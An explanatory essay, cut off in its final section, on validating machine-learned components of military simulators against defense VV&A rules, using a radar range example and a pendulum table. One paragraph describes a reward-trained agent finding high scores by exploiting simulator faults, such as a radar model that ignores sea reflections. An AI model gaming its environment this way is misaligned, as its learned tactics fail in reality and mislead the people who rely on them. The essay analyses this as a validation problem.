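# Conceptual model validation for learned components of military simulators

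## What conceptual model validation does, and why a learned component escapes it

Conceptual model validation is a step in building a simulation. Before anyone compares the simulation's results with real events, reviewers read the conceptual model, a written account of what the simulation represents, and judge whether its assumptions, structure and algorithms are sound for the intended use. The step matters a good deal in defense, where people often simulate things they cannot test, such as a war or a missile that nobody has built yet.

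A developer can also produce part of a simulator by machine learning. The developer collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the outputs fit the examples. A learned component rests on assumptions as much as any other model does, but nobody wrote them down, so a reviewer has no conceptual model to review. The assumptions are implicit in the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the model's internal calculations), the objective that the training procedure optimizes, and the final weights.

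Data documentation and interpretability might fill the gap. Data documentation is a structured record of where a dataset came from, what it covers, how its makers processed it and what it lacks. Interpretability methods describe, in terms a person can check, how a trained model computes its outputs. Whether either can substitute for conceptual model validation depends on what that validation accomplishes when it works, which is easiest to see in a simulation with no learned components.

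### The vocabulary of simulation checking

*Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000) lists US military uses of simulation, including training pilots in moving cockpits with a simulated sky outside the canopy, prototyping weapons on a computer, and having staffs at distant sites fight a virtual battle together. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) uses "model" for a representation of a system or process, "simulation" for running a model over time, and "referent" for the codified body of knowledge about the real thing. For an aircraft, the referent might include flight-test records and the laws of aerodynamics.

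A simulation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so any judgment of it depends on the intended use. The Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), an introductory guide, uses the example of a simulated tank. In an exercise that mixes simulated and live tanks, the simulated tank has to look real enough that trainees cannot tell it from a live one. In a study that compares weapons before a purchase, the tank's appearance hardly matters, but the simulated losses have to be accurate.

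VV&A stands for verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the finished model matches its developer's description and specifications, which the 2001 guide summarizes as "Did I build the thing right?" Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to allow the simulation's use for a stated purpose. Verification therefore needs a description to check the model against, while validation can begin with that description or wait for the model's results.

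Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University, set out the most useful map of the checks. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, distinguished the real system, the conceptual model of it (a set of equations, a flowchart or a logical description) and the computerized model that runs. Each check belongs to a particular place among them:

- Conceptual model validation determines that the underlying theories and assumptions are correct, and that the structure, logic and causal relationships are reasonable for the purpose.
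- Verification determines that the program implements the conceptual model correctly.
- Operational validation compares the behavior of the running model with the accuracy that its purpose demands, over the whole range of conditions in which people will use it. Where data from the real system exist, this means output comparison: setting the model's results beside those data.
- Data validity concerns the data that feed all of this, which must be adequate and correct.

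Developers write a conceptual model and revise it until it passes review, and only then write the program. If they later find a fault by comparing outputs, they go back to the stage that caused it and repeat the checks from there.

Sargent also described how reviewers carry out a conceptual review, which is partly statistical. If a model of a repair depot assumes that damaged vehicles arrive at random and independently of one another, an analyst can test that assumption against arrival records before any simulation exists. The rest is mainly expert judgment, using three techniques that all require a readable account of the model's logic. In face validation, people who know the real system study the equations or flowchart and say whether they are reasonable. In a structured walkthrough, the developer explains the model in detail to a group of peers. In a trace, reviewers follow one item, such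 as a damaged truck, through the model's logic to check that it goes where it should.

*Ideas About Simulation Conceptual Model Development* (Pace, 2000) proposes that a conceptual model should contain a simulation context, a set of simulation elements and a simulation concept. Pace wrote it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which has long worked on US defense simulations. The simulation context collects authoritative knowledge about the subject, such as physical laws for a missile, or doctrine and standard organization for an infantry battalion. It also sets bounds on the design, so a realistic missile model has to conserve momentum, while a cartoon missile need not. A simulation element describes one thing or process in the simulation by its assumptions, algorithms, data and relationships with other elements. The simulation concept describes how all the elements interact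 and adds practical features the user will need, such as pausing a run or recording data.

Some seemingly minor choices in such a document are important. A developer who puts a tank into a simulation has to decide whether to model the crew as one decision-maker or as several people who can misunderstand each other. A developer who borrows algorithms from two sources has to make sure that both assume the same shape for the Earth. Pace's template for the document has nine headings, including purpose, general assumptions, possible states and behaviors, and algorithms.

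### A radar model, worked through

Suppose an air-defense simulator needs a component that gives the distance at which a radar first detects an approaching aircraft. The traditional solution is the radar range equation. *The Radar Range Equation*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, derives it in three steps.

A transmitter sends out power Pₜ through an antenna of gain Gₜ, which concentrates it into a beam. At distance R the power has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², so each square meter at the target receives PₜGₜ / 4πR². The target scatters some of that back. Its radar cross-section σ, measured in square meters, expresses how large it appears to the radar, and the echo spreads over another sphere of area 4πR² on its way home. A receiving antenna of gain Gᵣ then collects the echo over an effective area of Gᵣλ² / 4π, where λ is the wavelength. Multiplied together, these give the received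 power:

Pᵣ = PₜGₜGᵣλ²σ / ((4π)³R⁴)

The radar detects the target when Pᵣ reaches some minimum signal. If we set Pᵣ equal to that minimum, solve for R and gather everything except the cross-section into one constant K, we get

Rₘₐₓ = K σ^(1/4)

A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. Suppose a radar detects a target of 1 square meter at 100 km, which fixes K at 100. The fourth root of 0.01 is about 0.316, so the same radar detects a stealthy target of 0.01 square meters at about 32 km.

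A reviewer who knows physics can judge that step without a stealthy aircraft, by checking that the signal spreads out twice, that two inverse squares make an inverse fourth power, and that the fourth root follows. The reviewer must then ask whether the assumptions behind the law, which the modeler has to have stated, hold for the intended use.

One assumption is free-space propagation. *A Guide to Basic Pulse-Radar Maximum-Range Calculation* (Blake, 1969), a US Naval Research Laboratory report, adds a factor to the equation for effects that do not occur in free space: absorption, shadowing by the ground, bending of the beam, and interference between the direct wave and its reflection from the surface. The factor is 1 in free space when the target is in the center of the beam. Near the sea surface the factor changes with distance, so the fourth-root law fails. If the model is intended for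 defense against sea-skimming missiles, a competent reviewer will send it back because of this assumption.

The model also assumes a fixed cross-section. A real aircraft's cross-section depends on the angle from which the radar sees it and fluctuates as the aircraft moves. Blake noted that engineers liked to use 1 square meter for a small aircraft seen from the nose, although the values for different "small" aircraft ran from less than 0.1 to more than 10. With K at 100, the law gives a range of 56 km for 0.1 square meters and 178 km for 10, so a careless choice of cross-section can put the range off by a factor of about three. The reviewer can decide whether that error is acceptable for the intended use.

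The detection threshold also matters because receiver noise sometimes hides a real echo and sometimes looks like one. Blake therefore objected that "maximum range" has no clear meaning without a detection probability, such as 50%. A reviewer would ask which probability the 100 km refers to and how many false alarms the operators will accept.

Blake acknowledged that such predictions are not an exact science. Many of the numbers in them are conventions, such as the rounded figure of 6,370 km for the Earth's radius, which treats the Earth as a perfect sphere. But because these conventions are written down, analysts can compare two radars on equal terms, and anyone who dislikes a convention can replace it and recalculate.

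Suppose a neural network fitted to logs of real detections replaces the equation. The logs cover transports and bombers with cross-sections between 10 and 40 square meters, and the fourth-root law happens to describe them perfectly, so detection ranges run from about 178 to 251 km. Many curves pass close to those points. Even a straight line between the two ends stays within 10 km of the law, an error of less than 5 percent. But at 0.01 square meters the same line gives about 153 km, where the law gives 32. Outside the range of the logs, nothing forces the network's curve to follow the law, the line or any other particular shape. A reviewer therefore cannot judge the network's predictions for small targets from its fit to large ones, and has no stated law between cross-section and range to accept or reject.

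The developer can describe other things, such as the number of layers, the training procedure and the error on logs held back for testing. A walkthrough of those would explain how the network was made, but it would leave out the physics of detection, which the reviewer of the radar equation could judge.

### The four functions

The radar example shows conceptual model validation doing four different jobs, and a substitute might manage some and fail at others.

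Conceptual model validation catches wrong assumptions early. A reviewer can reject free-space propagation for a sea-skimming missile before anyone has written code. Pace estimated that correcting an error early costs perhaps a few percent of what it costs to correct the same error late. The figure comes from general software engineering and probably doesn't hold exactly for simulators, but there is little dispute that early correction costs less. For the network, the equivalent mistake is having no logs from low-flying targets over water, and people find it only when they test the finished component over water or check the logs with that use in mind.

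The conceptual model gives verification a standard. If the programmer types a square root where the model has a fourth root, the range for the stealthy target comes out at 10 km, and a tester who has the document can tell that the code is wrong. Handoffs between documents and code cause errors like this. Pace cited the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, which came from a failure to convert units. A tester can still verify some things about a network, such as whether the software performs the operations its architecture calls for or whether its average error meets the requirement. But if the network returns 153 km for the stealthy target, the tester has no description that shows the answer is wrong.

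Conceptual model validation establishes limits of use. The radar model's assumptions become conditions: no jamming, no rain, no clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings), and a target small enough to count as a point. An official can then grant what the 2001 guide calls limited accreditation, which confines the simulation to uses where the risk is acceptable. *Stop Chasing the Perfect Requirement Specification* (Morse, Aros and Rowan, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School paper on how the US military buys simulations, argued that an analyst may do better with a less powerful simulation whose simplifications are known, because the study can allow for them. For the network, a good record of the logs would at least supply the training domain, the range of conditions that the data cover. A user could see from it that 0.01 square meters lies outside that range, but not what goes wrong there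 or how badly.

The fourth function of conceptual model validation, and the hardest for military simulation to do without, is to justify using a simulation where no real data exist. An enemy's stealth aircraft is not available for testing, and a planned radar has no logs. The 32 km figure still has some value in such cases because it follows from a law that reviewers have accepted under conditions they have examined. Pace called the conceptual model "the only rational basis" for judging a simulation under untested circumstances. This is a practitioner's argument, and no experiment backs it. Sargent was more guarded. He wrote that where people cannot collect data on the real system, which is often the case, very high confidence in a model is usually out of reach, and analysts fall back on exploring its behavior and comparing it with other models. Conceptual model validation therefore provides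 a reasoned case for using the simulation, but not proof.

All four depend on a written account, which often doesn't exist. Morse and colleagues reported that conceptual model documentation is rare for US military simulations, even though verification and validation require it, and that people call a simulation delivered without it a "black box". For example, the work orders for the first version of Wargame 2000, a missile-defense simulation from the late 1990s, did not call for separate conceptual model documents, so the developer gave the expert reviewers software design descriptions and detailed requirements. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the experts misread them, and the resulting conceptual models were less complete and less robust than the project wanted. For the next version, the team moved toward descriptions in the form of a scientific paper, with assumptions and limitations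 spelled out.

Not every hand-written simulator is fully documented, so it would be unfair to hold learned components to that ideal. There is still a difference in kind. A patient engineer can find a fourth root in undocumented code and use it to reconstruct the physics the programmer had in mind, whereas the network's weights were never based on a programmer's statement of the physics.

### Where the assumptions lie

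*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) described conventional scientific computing as deductive, because the modeler derives equations from conservation laws and physical properties. Machine learning is inductive, and the relationships it extracts from data or from existing models need not be causal. Sandia News, from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, drew the same contrast by comparing how the two kinds of model use data. In a conventional model, data calibrate some parameters or test the result, while a machine-learned model depends primarily on the data. In Sargent's scheme, much of what used to depend on conceptual model validity therefore depends on data validity. Sargent wrote that beyond following good collection procedures, testing known relationships and checking outliers, not much can be done to establish that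 data are correct.

Developers can still record the model's purpose, the conditions for which they built and tested it, the structure they chose and the alternatives they rejected, as Jakeman and colleagues recommended. Such a record can replace more of a conceptual model for some kinds of component than for others, and military simulators can include at least five kinds.

An emulator imitates an existing simulation, usually to save computing time. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts how fast a Greenland glacier flows from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The training data came from a conventional code built on the shallow-shelf approximation, a simplified form of the equations for flowing ice. The emulator inherits that approximation, and a reviewer can read about it and decide whether it suits the question without examining the network. A review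 of the original code cannot cover the quality of the imitation, which depends on the runs the developer chose for training, but the developer can check the emulator against the original code. If an emulator of the radar equation learned from targets of 10 to 40 square meters, the developer can compute the right answer for a target of 0.01 square meters and compare. This makes the emulator the easiest of the five to deal with, provided that the original code has a sound and documented conceptual model.

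A model fitted to measurements, such as the network trained on detection logs, has no such parent. Its assumptions are largely facts about the logs, such as which radars, seasons and aircraft they cover and who decided what to record. A log that contains only successful detections omits the targets the radar missed, and a network fitted to it will carry that omission into the simulator. Some designs keep part of the theory explicit. Jakeman and colleagues described methods that learn readable equations, methods that build known physical laws into the training objective, and hybrids that place a learned part inside a conventional code. In the radar case, a developer could keep the fourth-root law in ordinary code and let a network supply only the correction for propagation near the sea. The reviewer could then judge the law as before and would lack an explanation only for the correction.

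Training a model to imitate people assumes that they resemble the people the simulator has to represent. For example, a developer might train a network to control a simulated enemy pilot using recordings of human pilots in exercises. The recordings show what particular pilots did in particular situations, and those pilots may have been friendly pilots playing the enemy, flying under peacetime safety rules, with no one shooting at them. The traditional alternative is a set of rules drawn from doctrine. A specialist can read a rule such as "turn back when fuel falls below a third" and say that no squadron would do this. Written doctrine may well exist as a referent for the network too, but nothing in the training makes the network follow it.

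An agent trained by reward learns by trying actions in a simulator and receiving a score. A tactician can check whether the reward formula rewards the right things, for example whether it penalizes the loss of an aircraft heavily enough. Reviewers can also examine the simulator's conceptual model, if it has one. Neither describes the tactics the agent learns, which also depend on the opponents it met in training and on the simulator's faults, since an agent searching for a high score may find one where the simulator is wrong. If the radar component ignores reflections from the sea, the agent can settle on a way of flying that works only against the simulated radar. A simulator that officials accredited for training people, who would never think of flying that way, may therefore be unfit for training an agent, which in VV&A terms is a new intended use.

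The developer of a simulator has the least control when the learned component is a general language model playing a role, such as an enemy commander in a wargame. The assumptions lie in a large body of text that other people gathered for other purposes, in the later training that shaped how the model responds, and in the prompt, the written instructions for the role. The developer writes only the prompt, which can be mistaken for a conceptual model. It might describe a cautious commander who is short of fuel and distrusts the allies, and a reviewer can judge whether that description is fair. But while the fourth-root law in the radar document is also the calculation that the code performs, the prompt is only an input, so the reviewer has to run the game to find out whether the commander's orders will be cautious. The finding may no longer hold if the company that supplies the model replaces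 it with a new version, because the same prompt may then produce a different commander.

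## What defense rules and guidance require

Officials who accredit simulators with learned components work from texts designed mainly for hand-written models. In the United States, these texts differ in how binding they are. An instruction sets policy for every simulation the Department of Defense uses, and a manual adds stricter procedures for simulations that stand in for live weapons tests. A military standard supplies templates for the paperwork, and various guides offer nonbinding advice. Neither the instruction nor the manual includes directions for cases where no conceptual model exists, so their exact wording matters.

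### The basic instruction

The Department of Defense issued Instruction 5000.61, its general rule on VV&A, in September 2024, replacing a 2009 version. It requires models, simulations and their data to be verified and validated throughout their lives, and requires an official to accredit them for a specific intended use. The effort may vary with the importance and risk of the decision the simulation supports.

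The instruction doesn't name conceptual model validation as a step, but it presupposes something like a conceptual model, because it defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". The glossary defines "referent", "pedigree" and "metadata", but not "conceptual description", so what counts as one is unclear. The instruction also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the description is sound before verification begins. A team could verify a program against a flawed description and discover the problem only at validation. The instruction defines validation broadly enough to cover a review of assumptions, an output comparison or both.

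The instruction also requires the written record to identify, at a minimum, the model version, the intended use, the accreditation criteria, and the data sources with their dates and metadata. It must also summarize the model's capabilities, limitations, risks and assumptions. The developer of the radar network from the previous section could supply most of this. The logs have a source and a date, and the range of cross-sections they cover belongs under limitations.

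The entry for assumptions is harder to fill in. The developer of a radar equation would list free-space propagation and a fixed cross-section, and a reviewer could dispute either one. The developer of the network can write that future targets will resemble the logged ones, but every fitted model relies on that assumption, and it gives a physicist little to dispute. The instruction has no test of whether such an entry is adequate. Its requirement to record data sources already makes a modest form of data documentation compulsory. This requirement is more valuable for a learned component than for a conventional model, because it covers the data that produced the model's behavior rather than mostly inputs.

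The accrediting official also depends on other authorities for some validation decisions. The Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority for representations of foreign forces, and each military service has the same role for its own forces in widely shared models. Intelligence analysts would therefore review a learned model of an enemy pilot, but they would have no written rules of behavior to examine and could judge the model only by how it flies.

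The instruction does not forbid accrediting a component that lacks a conceptual model. The official can accept a thin description, ask for more evidence, narrow the intended use or refuse. The official still had this discretion in spring 2026, when Morse and colleagues cited the 2024 text as the current mandate. By then the department had abolished its old process for setting requirements for new military systems. Morse and colleagues proposed using this change to require the office that requests a simulation to validate its conceptual model before development starts. The proposal would help only with simulations that have a conceptual model.

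### Where the step does appear

The Department of Defense explicitly covers conceptual model validation in *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), a standard usually called MIL-STD-3022 and last changed in April 2012. It provides templates for four documents: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation (V&V) plan, a V&V report and an accreditation report. The V&V plan lists conceptual model validation tasks separately from the checks on data, design, implementation and results. The standard also calls for the V&V report to document assumptions, limitations, risks and unresolved issues.

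The templates' practical advantage for a learned component is that they make omissions visible. A developer without a conceptual model must leave the heading blank, explain why it doesn't apply or put something else under it, and the accrediting official will see which. But Instruction 5000.61 only recommends following the templates "to the maximum extent practicable".

Officials can make them binding by contract. Blais (2008), in *Toward a Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) Ontology*, explained that the standard comes with data item descriptions, which are ready-made document specifications that a buyer can put into a contract. These would oblige a developer to report on conceptual model validation, but not to produce a good conceptual model. Morse and colleagues noted that acquisition rules contain no explicit requirement for conceptual model documentation.

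The department's Recommended Practices Guide, an advisory handbook on VV&A, describes the fullest version of the procedure. Reviewers examine the requirements, then the conceptual model, the design and the implementation, and finally validate the results. A process model from NATO's MSG-054 task group, which worked on VV&A for linked simulations, also makes conceptual model validation a separate phase, the third. Both sequences assume that a person writes down a design and then builds it. Training a learned component reverses part of that order, because the relationships a reviewer would want to examine in the third phase do not exist until implementation.

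Neither sequence is rigid. The Department of Defense's *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) Recommended Practices Guide (RPG) Use Case Overview* lists case studies of how teams tailored the process to particular simulations. The Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV), an international guide that grew partly out of NATO work, goes further by treating V&V as an argument. The team breaks the question of whether a simulation is acceptable for its use into narrower claims and collects evidence for each. With a learned component, the team could keep a claim such as "detection range falls correctly for small targets" and look for evidence other than a written derivation. The method helps organize that search but can't guarantee that the evidence exists.

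The conceptual model has a smaller role in the newest guidance. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a nine-step approach from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the department. The first five steps settle the intended use, the outputs to measure, the factors that affect them, the acceptability criteria and the amount of data needed. In step six, the team alternates between modeling and testing until the model is good enough. In step seven, it verifies that the final simulation represents "the intended conceptual model", and in step eight, it compares outputs with real data using statistical methods. Step nine is to judge whether the simulation is acceptable.

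None of the guidebook's nine steps includes a check of whether the conceptual model is right. A team with a learned component could carry out eight of them without a conceptual model and would have trouble only with step seven. This emphasis is understandable because the guidebook comes from the department's two testing offices, which are mainly interested in how to compare a simulation with test data. The guidebook does call for expert judgment in regions where nobody can collect live data, but it gives the experts no document to judge, so they would have to work from the model's outputs and their own knowledge of the subject.

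Even step seven can be partly carried out for the radar network. Morse and colleagues point to a US Navy handbook that distinguishes requirements verification, which checks a simulation against the list of things it must do, from design verification, which checks it against the conceptual model. Only requirements verification is possible for the radar network.

### Stricter rules for operational tests

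Before the US military fields a major weapon, testers try it under realistic conditions (operational testing) and examine the damage it inflicts and withstands (live fire testing). The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, known as Manual 5000.102, governs simulations used in place of live data in these tests. It took effect in December 2024 under the authority of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's senior official for such tests.

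Under this manual, V&V plans "must follow" the outline in MIL-STD-3022. The operational testing rules therefore include conceptual model validation by reference, although the manual doesn't discuss it. The manual doesn't mention learned components of simulators either. Apart from references to other documents, it mentions artificial intelligence only once, as a tool that might help people carry out VV&A. Several of its clauses still matter a great deal for learned components.

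One requirement bars developers from validating a simulation with data used to "create, fit, or train it". For a conventional model, this excludes the measurements used to adjust a few parameters, but for a neural network it excludes the entire training set. It should also exclude what machine learning engineers call validation data, because using those data to choose settings such as the size of the network helps fit the model.

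The clause increases the amount of live data a program needs, because the manual also requires developers to keep improving the simulation with new live data. Suppose a program flies 30 test sorties against a radar, trains the network on 20 and holds back 10. If the network does badly on the 10 and the developer retrains it on all 30, no data remain for validating the new version, and the program has to fly more sorties. The same rule applies to a hand-written model, but an engineer can sometimes trace a bad prediction to a wrong assumption and correct it without refitting the model to the data.

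A developer can also easily satisfy the clause while proving little, by setting aside every tenth entry in the detection logs before training and validating on those. The entries are new to the network, but they come from the same large aircraft as the training data, so they would reveal nothing about how the network performs on a target of 0.01 square meters.

Other clauses guard against this. An official may not accredit a simulation until the team has completed V&V for the intended part of the "operational envelope", the range of conditions of interest. The V&V plan must state how much of the envelope the live data will cover. It must also describe conditions that the team will not vary, and missing parameters that might significantly influence the results. For the radar network, a careful reviewer would expect an entry on the sea surface, because the logs contain no low-flying targets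 over water. A reviewer of the radar equation would raise a similar objection to free-space propagation. Identifying the gap doesn't require access to the network's weights, but someone must know that the sea surface matters.

When there are not enough live data, the manual says the team can test how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the inputs, compare the simulation with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. All three methods are possible with a learned component. Their aim is to determine "what, if any, information" people can get from the simulation, so completing a sensitivity analysis does not guarantee accreditation.

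The manual also permits "structural validation", which means breaking a model into parts and validating each part and all the connections between them. Some parts may be suitable for laboratory tests even if the whole is not. A conventional radar model divides into antenna, propagation, target and receiver, and an engineer can measure an antenna's gain on a bench. The layers of a neural network don't correspond to such parts, so a tester can only validate the network as a whole unless interpretability methods can find meaningful parts inside it. But if a hybrid model keeps the fourth-root law in ordinary code, the team can validate the law and the learned correction separately and then check how they work together.

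A further clause allows the team to use "physical law or other well-established sources of knowledge" to extrapolate results from one part of the envelope to another where no live data exist, provided that the team understands the limitations and quantifies the uncertainty. This clause permits the kind of argument that justified the 32 km figure for the stealthy target. The radar equation qualifies because the code computes the physical law itself, but the network does not qualify, however well it fits the logs.

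An official can still check the network against the law. If the network predicts detection of the stealthy target at 153 km and the law predicts 32 km, the disagreement is reason enough to reject the network for small targets. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since it would cover only the cases somebody thought to compare. If the law is reliable enough to check the network everywhere outside the logs, it may be simpler to use the law there and drop the network.

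The only learned components that the manual addresses are emulators, which analysts may use to understand a simulation's results across the envelope and to help estimate uncertainty. The techniques that the 2025 guidebook recommends for this include Gaussian processes for deterministic simulations with continuous outputs and decision trees for simulations whose outputs fall into categories. A Gaussian process estimates a smooth function and its uncertainty from a limited number of runs. Both texts describe using emulators to study a simulation that is still available, and neither sets out rules for an emulator that replaces the original in the simulator.

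The manual also warns that in some instances a lack of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulation for part of the envelope. This conflicts with its first example of a simulation critical to operational testing, one that represents enemy weapons and targets when the real ones are unavailable. The manual leaves the conflict to judgment. For major programs, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may approve exceptions, including a waiver to run a simulation for the official record before accreditation.

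### The AI manual covers the weapon

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, sets detailed rules for checking machine learning in AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its starting point is that these systems derive their logic from patterns in training data, which is the same problem that a learned component creates in a simulator.

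The manual's remedies rely heavily on data. Test plans must include data cards, which briefly describe how a dataset was collected and processed, and model cards, which describe a trained model's uses, limitations and measured performance. The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers must also keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that contains examples unlike the training data. That last requirement would catch the developer who validates on every tenth log entry. Testers must also consider interpretability, the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions, but the manual sets no threshold for it and prescribes no method.

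But the manual's subject is the system under test. For simulations that supplement live data, it refers readers back to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. This separate clause suggests that the drafters had weapons and other fielded equipment in mind. The glossary's definition of an AI-enabled system, however, covers any software that operates even partly by AI, so a simulator with a learned component could arguably qualify, particularly if the department buys it as a system in its own right. The department's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems and of autonomous systems also focus on the system under test.

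Testers are entitled to the training data for a network that a missile uses to recognize ships, and must receive a data card for it. If a similar network represents the enemy's radar in the simulator that evaluates the missile, Manual 5000.102 gives the government access to the simulation tools, their results and the VV&A reports, but has no specific clause on training data. Yet an error in either network could lead to the same wrong decision about the missile.

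Nothing prevents an official from closing much of this gap by writing a simulator contract that requires data cards, training data and an independent test set, modeled on Manual 5000.101. This approach would be hardest to apply to the components that most need it, because the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Even the rules for weapons therefore don't cover an agent that learned its tactics by trial and error, or a language model playing an enemy commander.

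### The precedent of the knowledge base

Defense modelers faced a related problem well before neural networks came into wide use. An older type of human behavior model has two parts. The inference engine is general-purpose code that decides which rules apply and in what order. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, such as when a tank platoon withdraws or how a pilot responds to a missile warning. The same engine can simulate a cautious commander or a reckless one, depending on the knowledge base, so reviewing the engine's design reveals little about how the model will behave.

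Defense guidance on models that reason from a knowledge base made validating that knowledge base a separate step. Reviewers could examine the conceptual model of how the engine reasons, then ask specialists whether the rules were correct, complete and consistent with one another. They still had to test the assembled model, because rules that are sensible individually can interact badly.

The precedent supports checking a model's content separately from its mechanism. In a network, the mechanism is roughly the architecture and training procedure, and the content comes from the data. A reviewer could validate a description of the mechanism and then examine the content, much as reviewers did with the engine and the knowledge base.

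A knowledge base contains the rules that the model will follow, so a specialist who removes a bad rule corrects the model's behavior. Training data are closer to the interviews from which an engineer would once have written the rules. Good data can still produce bad rules, and the rules a network learns are spread through its weights, where the specialist can't read them. Checking the data therefore replaces only the review of the source material. A full equivalent of knowledge-base validation would also need a way to read what the network learned, which is a task for interpretability.

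### Two readings of the rules

Since the instruction does not define "conceptual description", an official can interpret the requirement in two ways.

On a permissive reading, a learned component's architecture, training objective and data specification serve as its conceptual description. The developer writes these down, and verification checks that the software and the training run match them. The instruction supports this reading by making VV&A "flexible, tailorable, and adaptable". A NATO definition quoted by Morse and colleagues also supports it, because it says a conceptual model includes "logic, architecture, algorithms, available data" and explicit assumptions and limitations. Any developer of a network can supply the architecture and available data.

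The same definition also weighs against the permissive reading, because it asks for the logic, the assumptions, and a description of what the simulation represents internally. A list of layers and datasets contains none of these. Manual 5000.101 notes that training can produce different models from the same inputs on different runs. Two radar networks could therefore match the same architecture and data specification, and both pass verification against it, while one predicts detection of the stealthy target at 153 km and the other at 32 km. The check could find a corrupted file or a wrong setting, but not a wrong relationship between cross-section and range.

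On a strict reading, the requirement is unmet. The accrediting official would record that no adequate conceptual description exists and accredit the component only for conditions in which independent data have confirmed its outputs. The radar network could then be used for aircraft of 10 to 40 square meters over land, and any other use would need new data or a different model. This reading fits the clauses of Manual 5000.102 on the operational envelope and on refusing accreditation. Its drawback is that it rules out use where no data exist, which is where the military most needs simulation. It would also count against the many hand-written simulators that lack documentation.

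Neither the instruction nor the two manuals specify which of these readings applies. For operational testing, the strict one seems closer to the text, because the manual requires evidence for each region of use and makes no exception for a model with a well-described architecture. The permissive reading works best for an emulator, whose developer can put the original simulation's conceptual model on file. Outside operational testing, such as in a training exercise where a wrong answer does little harm, the instruction allows either reading.

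A language model that plays an enemy commander is hard to validate under either reading. If the supplier keeps its architecture and training data secret, the developer can't provide even the description that the permissive reading requires. No live data exist on how the real commander would act in a war. An official who still accredits the model for a low-risk exercise must record which version the team examined, so the accreditation does not cover later versions from the supplier.

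## Why matching outputs does not establish sound structure

On the strict reading of the defense rules, a learned component may be used only in conditions where independent data have confirmed its outputs. Even a very close match to real data does not show that the component has captured the process behind them or will keep working in other conditions. Some modelers made the same point about hand-written simulations long before neural networks became common.

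### Causal and correlational models

System dynamics simulates businesses, economies and other social systems with equations for how their parts affect one another. Critics complained that the field had no objective statistical procedure for validation. Barlas and Carpenter (1987), in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*, answered by distinguishing two kinds of mathematical model. The equations of a causal model describe how the system works, so the model is a theory of the system and can explain as well as predict. A correlational model expresses observed associations that its users assume will hold within some range of values.

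A correlational model needs only accurate output, but a causal model also needs defensible equations. A critic can refute a causal model by showing that one equation conflicts with a known cause, even if the model's overall output agrees well with the data. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, called this standard "right behavior for the right reasons" and recommended testing structure first. Modelers compare the equations with what people know about the system, then run the model under extreme or altered conditions, and only then measure how well it reproduces real behavior.

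Barlas also noted that the usual statistical test for comparing outputs gives a strong result only when it rejects the hypothesis that the model and the real system behave identically. The developer hopes the test will not reject this hypothesis, but that outcome is only weak evidence that the two behave identically. Ten test sorties, for example, may reveal no difference because ten is too few.

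A radar model with unsound structure can still produce correct outputs. In the radar equation, detection range is a constant K times the fourth root of the target's cross-section. Suppose a developer overstates every cross-section by a factor of 16 and sets K at half its true value. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the errors cancel and every detection range is correct. Results become wrong when a missile model elsewhere in the simulator uses the inflated cross-sections, or when someone corrects only one of the two errors.

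Tolk (2024) argued in *Hybrid Modeling Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation Paradigms* that models combined in one simulation, including AI models, need consistent assumptions so that no component contradicts another about the state of the system. By this argument, we can't judge a learned component by its outputs alone, even though it is correlational by construction.

The right standard depends on how the simulator is used. Suppose the aircraft with large cross-sections in the radar logs also flew high, and the network learned to use altitude as a sign of size. It would predict new, similar flights well. But if an analyst moves a bomber to low altitude to see what happens, the network may treat it as a small aircraft. The analyst is asking a causal question, so the network's response to altitude should meet the causal standard. The correlational standard is reasonable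 for a component that only ever receives inputs like those in its logs.

### Many functions fit the same data

The general problem is underdetermination, which means that the data do not single out one model. Let D be the training domain, f the true relationship and ε the largest error that the intended use can tolerate. A model g passes a perfect output comparison on D if

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

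This condition places no limit on g outside D. If g passes, so does g + h for any function h that is zero throughout D, however large h is elsewhere. Machine learning researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models of a given class whose error on a test dataset is within ε of a reference model's error.

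A pendulum is a simple example. When it hangs x radians from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to sin x. The polynomial x − x³/6 is very close to sin x for small angles. Suppose all the data come from gentle swings, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, or about 29 degrees to either side.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 | 0.00026 |
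| 1 | 0.8415 | 0.8333 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.9093 | 0.6667 | 0.2426 |
| 3 | 0.1411 | −1.5000 | 1.6411 |
| 5 | −0.9589 | −15.8333 | 14.8744 |

Within the training domain, the two functions differ by less than 0.0003, so both would meet an accuracy requirement of 0.001. At x = 5, where the pendulum has swung over the top, they differ by almost 15. Beyond about 140 degrees, the polynomial has gravity pulling the wrong way.

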